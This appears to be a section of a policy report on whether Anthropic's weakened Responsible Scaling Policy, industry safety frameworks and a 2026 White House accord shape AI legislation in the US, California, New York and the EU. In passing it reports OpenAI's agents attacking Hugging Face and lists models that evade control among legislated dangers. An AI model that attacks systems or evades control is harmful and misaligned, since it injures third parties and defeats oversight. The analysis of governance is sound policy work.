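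The argument also doesn't justify everything Anthropic uses it to justify. Anthropic fears that a careful developer will pause and reckless ones will overtake it, but its policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise in advance. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left out commitments that would barely slow a company down. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

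### Why the GovAI authors prefer the weaker promise

Williams and Freund nevertheless think Anthropic was right to change the policy. In their view, it had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when the time came, which they already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think a promise that nobody will keep is worse than an honest account of what the company will do.

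They also describe an incentive in the old policy that should worry anyone who wants to write an RSP into law. If a developer must begin a ruinously expensive pause when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the people running the tests have a reason not to find that it has. With the pause gone, Anthropic can report a high risk without having to stop work. A law with automatic penalties would create the same incentive unless someone other than the developer ran the tests.

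Officials lose the signal that a pause would have sent. If Anthropic had stopped training a model because it could not make the model safe, the decision would have cost a great deal of money and been very hard to ignore. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would cause the same reaction, even if it concluded that the risk was unacceptable and that the company would go ahead anyway. Such a report is a weaker signal because the company loses much less by publishing it than by pausing, though an embarrassing admission does do some harm.

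### Compliance at other companies

One company's change of policy is weak evidence about voluntary commitments in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

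The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well and keeps quiet about how would score zero. Some silence about security is sensible. There were also easy points, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such content. And nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action by a company that in fact changes nothing, and the White House set up no way to check. Even so, after at least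 fifteen months, most signatories had not shown the public that they were doing what they had promised the president. (Apple had signed only in July 2024.)

Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed, but they do no better when outsiders compare them with practice in older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A framework that combined the best provision from every company would have scored 54, so most developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

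The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the study scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Its authors work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2 of the RSP, which still implied a pause.

While the study was under way, two other companies revised their frameworks, and both weakened some provisions without a clear explanation. xAI changed what it "would" do in its February 2025 draft to what it "may" do in the final version that August. The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Google DeepMind made several definitions vaguer and began to let its release decisions depend on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several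 developers do this, each one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to lower theirs.

The xAI case closely fits the prediction, although it involved a draft rather than a promise. Anthropic's record fits it too. The company kept the ASL-3 commitment, which it describes as affordable, and applied the safeguards even when the evidence for needing them was unclear. But in May 2025, the same month it activated them, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to its page of policy updates. It then dropped the commitments that it expected to be much more expensive. So voluntary commitments can be effective up to a cost that the company chooses, and the safeguards that matter most for catastrophic risk are likely to cost more than that.

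### What officials can learn from a dropped promise

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that careful companies generally keep their promises and that they give them up once they become expensive. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the most careful company would drop its main promise within three years with a probability of 20 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second. After seeing it happen, the official should put the chance that promises give way at

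0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78 percent.

The company's statement that voluntary commitments are not enough should change the official's mind much less, since a company might well say so in either case. If the probability of the statement is 60 percent in one case and 70 percent in the other, the official's estimate rises only from 50 to 54 percent. The official also doesn't have to trust Anthropic to learn from what it did. Someone who thinks Amodei's warnings are pure marketing can still compare two versions of the RSP and see that one promises less.

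Trust does matter for the rest of the message, because Anthropic wants officials to believe that the danger is grave, and much of the evidence about its unreleased models comes from the company. Officials could conclude from version 3.0 that competition was strong enough to make even a frightened company give way, which is a reason to pass a law, or that the company was never as frightened as it claimed, which is a reason to ignore the company. Williams and Freund report that some people have already lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

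The weakening of the RSP makes Anthropic more believable about the flaws of voluntary measures but less believable about the danger of AI. This hurts the disclaimer overall, because warning about the danger does more to strengthen the case for a law. Outside evidence can make up for some of the lost credibility, since METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack don't depend on Anthropic's reputation.

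Officials may also not notice the change. It weakened one company's policy without reducing the number of companies that have one, and the officials surveyed by Malhotra and colleagues responded much less to how strict the policies were than to how many companies took part. The real effect may be larger, because a broken promise is more newsworthy than a low number in a survey question, but those experiments never tested a company that backed out. Opponents of strict rules can also now say that even Anthropic found its own safeguards unrealistic.

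Anthropic could make better use of the episode than its opponents do. In his strongest warning, in November 2026, Amodei imagined a careless competitor while Anthropic itself behaved safely. The history of the RSP is a more awkward example but probably a more persuasive one, because a company that takes the danger seriously gave up a promise it thought it could not sustain alone. An Anthropic witness could tell a congressional committee this and ask for a law requiring the safeguards that the company moved into its industry recommendations. Such a law would demand more than Anthropic already does, so it would avoid the main weakness of codification.

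The material for this testimony should already exist. Anthropic says its Risk Reports will describe the gaps between its current safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, in the hope that publicity will lead to better policy. The reports would give officials a list, updated at least twice a year, of measures the company thinks are necessary but is not taking.

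## Tracing how lawmakers and governments used the voluntary policies

Anthropic can publish a list of missing safeguards, but officials decide what to do with it. Bill findings, signing and veto messages, hearings and remarks to reporters contain evidence of how officials use company policies. These records show which arguments an official thought worth making, but not what the official privately believes.

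### What to look for

If Anthropic's warnings work, some officials are likely to repeat them or treat company policies as drafts for a law. Officials are likely to cite the policies as a reason to delay a law if Anthropic's conduct influences them more than its warnings do.

A single quotation proves little, because officials often pick arguments to suit decisions they have already made. Suppose a party leader who has always opposed AI rules praises a voluntary pact. In this invented example, there is an 80 percent chance he would do so if the pact had made him less interested in a law, and a 60 percent chance if it had made no difference. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the pact mattered at only 57 percent. A senator who drops her own bill and gives the pact as her reason is much stronger evidence. If the corresponding probabilities are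 50 and 2 percent, the estimate rises to 96 percent.

Dates help as well, since a statement can't have caused a position that an official took before anyone made it.

The effect of a company's warnings is harder to separate from the effect of its policies. Legislators who copy a safety policy into law may have listened to the company's warning that voluntary policies are not enough, or they may have found the text useful. The warning influenced them only in the first case.

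### Codification in California, New York and the European Union

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that company frameworks have informed binding rules in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI). The table compares the main duties in these rules with what leading companies had already promised. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

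| | Company practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve developers had published one by December 2025 | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and carry it out, describing tests "in detail" | Write one before putting a model on the market |
| Dangers | Anthropic: CBRN weapons, automated AI research. OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade control | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
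| Reports to government | Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised notice when a model reached certain capability levels | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incidents within 72 hours | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | None in the Code, but it serves to show compliance with binding duties |

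The duty to have a framework is closest to existing practice. Both state laws require a developer to describe its own tests and safeguards, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been doing since 2023 or 2024. The main change for them is that they must now follow what they publish.

Other companies have more to do. Zhang and colleagues count twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, up from the original sixteen, and find that eight never published the framework they promised. Participation is therefore 60 percent, lower than the 75 percent suggested by the original list. A statute can cover any of the eight that are large enough and do business in the state.

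The new laws' reporting deadlines go well beyond company practice. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 security, which would inform officials about what the model could do. The laws also require developers to report quickly when something has gone wrong.

The EU Code is also more demanding in substance. Developers have to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass it, so that the authorities can prepare. The EU's AI Act still binds companies that decline to sign the Code, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. European officials thus used industry practice to fill in the details of a law without letting it replace the law.

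All three cases fit the hope that governments would treat company policies as drafts. But they aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because the RAISE Act's text is nearly identical to SB 53's. They are also better evidence that the policies were useful than that anyone heeded the warnings attached to them.

California offers a rough test of the warnings, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Anthropic argued for a law both times, more firmly the second time. That may have helped, but SB 53 also required little that leading companies weren't already doing. If that is why Newsom signed it, Anthropic's conduct helped to get a law passed but also to keep it modest.

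Zhang and colleagues now say that the weakening of the RSP strengthens the case for binding requirements, and they recommend that China require its developers to maintain frontier safety frameworks. They also quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually once a company gives up sharp thresholds. Anthropic's disclaimers support the same conclusion, but these researchers drew it from the company's actions. They are also advising governments, and it is not yet clear whether any official will make the same argument.

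### One document for the law and another for the company

Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps the RSP "for real". His complaint is relevant to how much writing voluntary policies into law achieves.

There are innocent reasons for having two documents. The RSP includes recommendations for the whole industry and details of Anthropic's internal governance that California does not require. A company that faces several similar laws may also want one stable text to show regulators and a separate policy it can revise as the science changes.

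But SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework it requires them to publish, because they could be penalized for breaking any promise in it. A cautious lawyer would put firm, easily met commitments in that framework and leave the ambitious ones in the voluntary policy, where the company can drop them at will. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the RSP less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If that promise appeared only in the RSP, California had no authority over its removal.

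Codification may therefore capture less of a company's policy than lawmakers expect, because they may see an impressive document, require one by law, and receive a more modest version written to comply. Anyone can check this by looking for each of the RSP's thresholds and safeguards in the compliance framework. If nearly all of them appear there, Mowshowitz is wrong about Anthropic. If the strictest ones are missing, Anthropic has told officials that its voluntary policy is not enough, but its disclaimer also needs to tell them how much of that policy the law leaves out.

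Mowshowitz is more worried about other developers. He has learned a lot from Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports, but he can't think of requirements for such reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a millionth of Anthropic's valuation when it went public, roughly $1.5 trillion, so the law depends heavily on companies caring about their reputation.

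### The caveat in the 2023 commitments

Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies' first national voluntary commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In remarks quoted by Claims Journal (2023), President Biden likewise called the commitments "a promising step, but we have a lot more work to do together".

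Officials who wanted a law could see without Anthropic's help that voluntary commitments were a stopgap, so Anthropic can't take the credit for this. The White House published the commitments in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and four months before Amodei told governments that such policies were no substitute for regulation.

The caveat was also prominent, since it appeared in the document itself and the president repeated it. Yet a year later, trade groups cited the commitments when they argued against SB 1047, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. Lobbyists used the commitments this way despite a caveat from the White House, so a caveat from one of the signatories is unlikely to stop them.

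### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

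The signatories agreed on four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
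2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports.

Companies that fall short face no penalty and don't have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

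In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States examines the accord's wording. The committee negotiates binding agreements with companies and must by law be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official says any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. The article describes the accord as less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

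The accord's caveat is also weaker than the one from 2023. In Biden's version, regulation would eventually replace the promises, whereas the 2026 signatories wrote only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Anthropic had to change very little to comply, because the RSP already provided for internal oversight and outside review. Amodei had been asking since June for a government power to block dangerous models, but the accord left it out.

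### How officials described it

Trump praised the accord as self-regulation. He spoke of "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also said it was "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." His answer expressed confidence in the people who run the companies, which a warning about the limits of their policies barely addresses.

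Other officials took the same position. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

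Amodei gave reporters a different account the same day, stressing that the accord was only "a start", by which he plainly meant that more should follow. But he was standing beside a president who had just praised self-policing, and the phrase left open what should come next and when. It was milder than what Anthropic had said in June, and much milder than Amodei's November essay.

His signature may have mattered more than his comment. Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment, and that this "should give people more confidence" in the technology. He could not have written "every" if Anthropic had stayed out. In the experiments on voluntary programmes, officials' support for regulation fell much further when all companies joined than when nearly all did. Anthropic's signature may therefore have added more reassurance than any other company's, since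 it is the developer best known for its warnings.

Anthropic still had some reason to sign. The White House already saw the company as an opponent, and refusing might have ended whatever influence it had left there. The four layers are also sensible precautions, and some of the other signatories may have lacked them. Anthropic could have kept both benefits by publishing a letter the same day that named the law it wanted and said its signature was no reason to delay that law.

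### Whether anyone used the accord against a bill

Critics of voluntary policies have feared since 2023 that officials asked about legislation would answer by describing what companies have promised. Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to doing this. After the meeting, he told reporters that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and continue deliberating, but he did not commit to any legislation. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he promoted the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review instead of describing a future law.

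The accord gave Johnson a better answer than a flat refusal, but he would very likely have declined to promise a bill that day even without it. He leads a party that has mostly followed Trump in resisting AI rules.

The Senate also turned down a bill on 29 September, but for other reasons. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for unanimous consent to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards and see new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules, mentioned the race with China and warned against haste. In Roll Call's account he doesn't mention the accord or any company's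 policy, and the White House released the accord's text only later that day.

Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported this early on the morning of the signing, so the accord can't have been the cause.

Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, that would have required advanced AI systems to have a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. He offered a committee to study the question, but Kennedy refused because he thought it would cause more delay. Paul didn't base his case for waiting on anything companies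 had done.

Andy Kim, a Democrat, argued for Warner's bill by citing both the recent safety incidents and the steps some companies had taken in response. Thom Tillis, a Republican, described the meeting as a way to get the process started and wanted to find out what "self-imposed regs" the industry could operate within, perhaps with some kind of certification. His position is harder to classify because such rules could be the first step towards a law or a replacement for one.

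### The libertarian case for the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the fullest argument that the accord can do the job of a law. It calls the accord a flexible form of self-regulation that avoids common pitfalls of government intervention. For instance, companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any. Cato also says the accord might end up "quelling some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation", which it considers an advantage. Critics of voluntary policies predict the same effect but consider it the harm such policies do.

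Cato argues that the accord could be enforced because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a developer that made a public commitment and then ignored it. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can enforce the accord. But the FTC would have to show that a company broke a definite promise, and "we believe each company should" is hardly definite. A later sentence of the accord, which states that the companies "are committed to doing this", would give the FTC a stronger basis for a case.

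Cato also acknowledges gaps in the accord. New developers that haven't signed aren't bound by it, and smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may later apply to them. The accord also doesn't define "robust" controls or what the government may do to a company that falls short. Cato worries that this leaves the executive branch free to improvise, and cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Amodei later used the first gap, the problem of the single defector, to argue that self-regulation can't be a complete solution. Cato recognized this gap but still called the accord a good roadmap, which suggests that Amodei's best argument may not persuade someone who distrusts regulators more than companies.

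### Replies that fit neither pattern

Some officials dismissed both the policies and the warnings. When Amodei published his five principles for legislation in November, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Casar clearly doesn't think Anthropic's conduct makes a law less urgent, but he already wanted one before Amodei published his principles, and he wasn't interested in Anthropic's draft.

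Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history to put restraint ahead of profit. Anthropic was one of those companies. Its disclaimers mostly concern careless rivals, but Schatz's argument applies to every developer, however careful. Voluntary policies would not persuade an official who reasons this way to accept self-regulation.

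Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied the worry to the proposed law. They argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regime that approves models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, even passing the law that Amodei wants would not end the problem of false reassurance.

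Regulators who already had legal powers acted without waiting for voluntary commitments. PYMNTS reports that bank supervisors in the United States and abroad began to act on AI-driven cyber risk months before the accord, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. Voluntary commitments risk crowding out regulation mainly where officials still need new legislation before they can act.

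Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The decision raised concerns about whether American companies would keep working with safety institutes abroad. A British minister could cite it as evidence that voluntary arrangements are not enough, as Anthropic itself has repeatedly said.

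### Other explanations

Party control explains much of what happened in Washington, but not all of it. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, a Reuters interview with Warner from about two weeks before the accord, also quotes two House Republicans. Roger Williams wanted to start by letting the private sector compete and grow, and Ralph Norman said, "I'm for limited government." Neither needed a voluntary policy to reach that view. But Kennedy is also a Republican, as is Josh Hawley, who called for mandatory testing of models on the day of the signing. In California, the same Democratic governor vetoed one safety bill and signed another.

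The incidents of summer 2026 explain why so many legislators were discussing AI. Reuters describes a sudden groundswell for federal intervention after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban after a series of such incidents. The White House felt the same pressure but moved toward lighter oversight. In June Trump had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and in September he endorsed an even lighter approach, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) observes. The government answered a demand for rules with a voluntary pact, and Anthropic's earlier warnings did not prevent it.

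Opponents of regulation can argue that it would help China compete with the United States, however well American companies behave. China's foreign ministry strengthened that argument in September, when it accused American companies of fearmongering and said that China had no plans to slow down. But China's own rules weaken it. Since August 2023, they have required Chinese developers of public chatbots that could sway opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release. These rules mostly concern content rather than catastrophic risks, but they show that China is willing to require some checks before release while it competes.

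Other companies were also lobbying. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Amodei published his call for binding rules eight days later. If a member of Congress became more interested in federal rules that month, the reason might have been OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

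### Where the warning may have mattered

The most plausible effect of Anthropic's warnings is the FRONTIER Act's power to block models. The discussion draft of early June did not include this power. Axios reported that Amodei asked for it on 10 June, and the bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced six weeks later included it.

The blocking power came after Amodei's request and is a specific change, which makes it stronger evidence of his influence than a general rise in concern. Codification also usually turns what companies already do into law, whereas no company was already letting a government overrule it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same six weeks, and that alone could have convinced two legislators that the government needed a way to stop a model. Dated drafts of the bill would help settle the question. If the blocking power was already there at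 the end of June, the attack can't explain it, and Amodei's request becomes the more likely cause. A memo from either office citing his essay would be better evidence still.

No other case goes that far. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code are consistent with governments taking Anthropic's advice to treat its policy as a prototype, but they are equally consistent with legislators finding a convenient model and never thinking about the advice. Officials' statements about the accord support the opposite explanation, that voluntary conduct gives them a reason to wait, but most of those officials had opposed regulation before there was an accord to cite.

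The Congress that meets in January 2027 should provide better evidence. Stanton reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill and could push one through, though the White House may not welcome it. Senate Democrats had hoped to act sooner. Warner wanted safety standards in law by the end of 2026, and Schatz wanted to take up the matter in the session after the election. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. The outcome may therefore depend on Republicans who are worried about AI but reluctant to regulate, who are also the members most likely to treat the accord as a reason to wait. If some of them supported similar rules before but now vote no and cite the accord, that would be evidence that it crowded out legislation.

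Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has proposed testing Anthropic by having someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's November essay describes, then asking the company to say publicly whether it supports or opposes the bill. Amodei has promised to make advocating for such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills anyway, but says he would love to be wrong.
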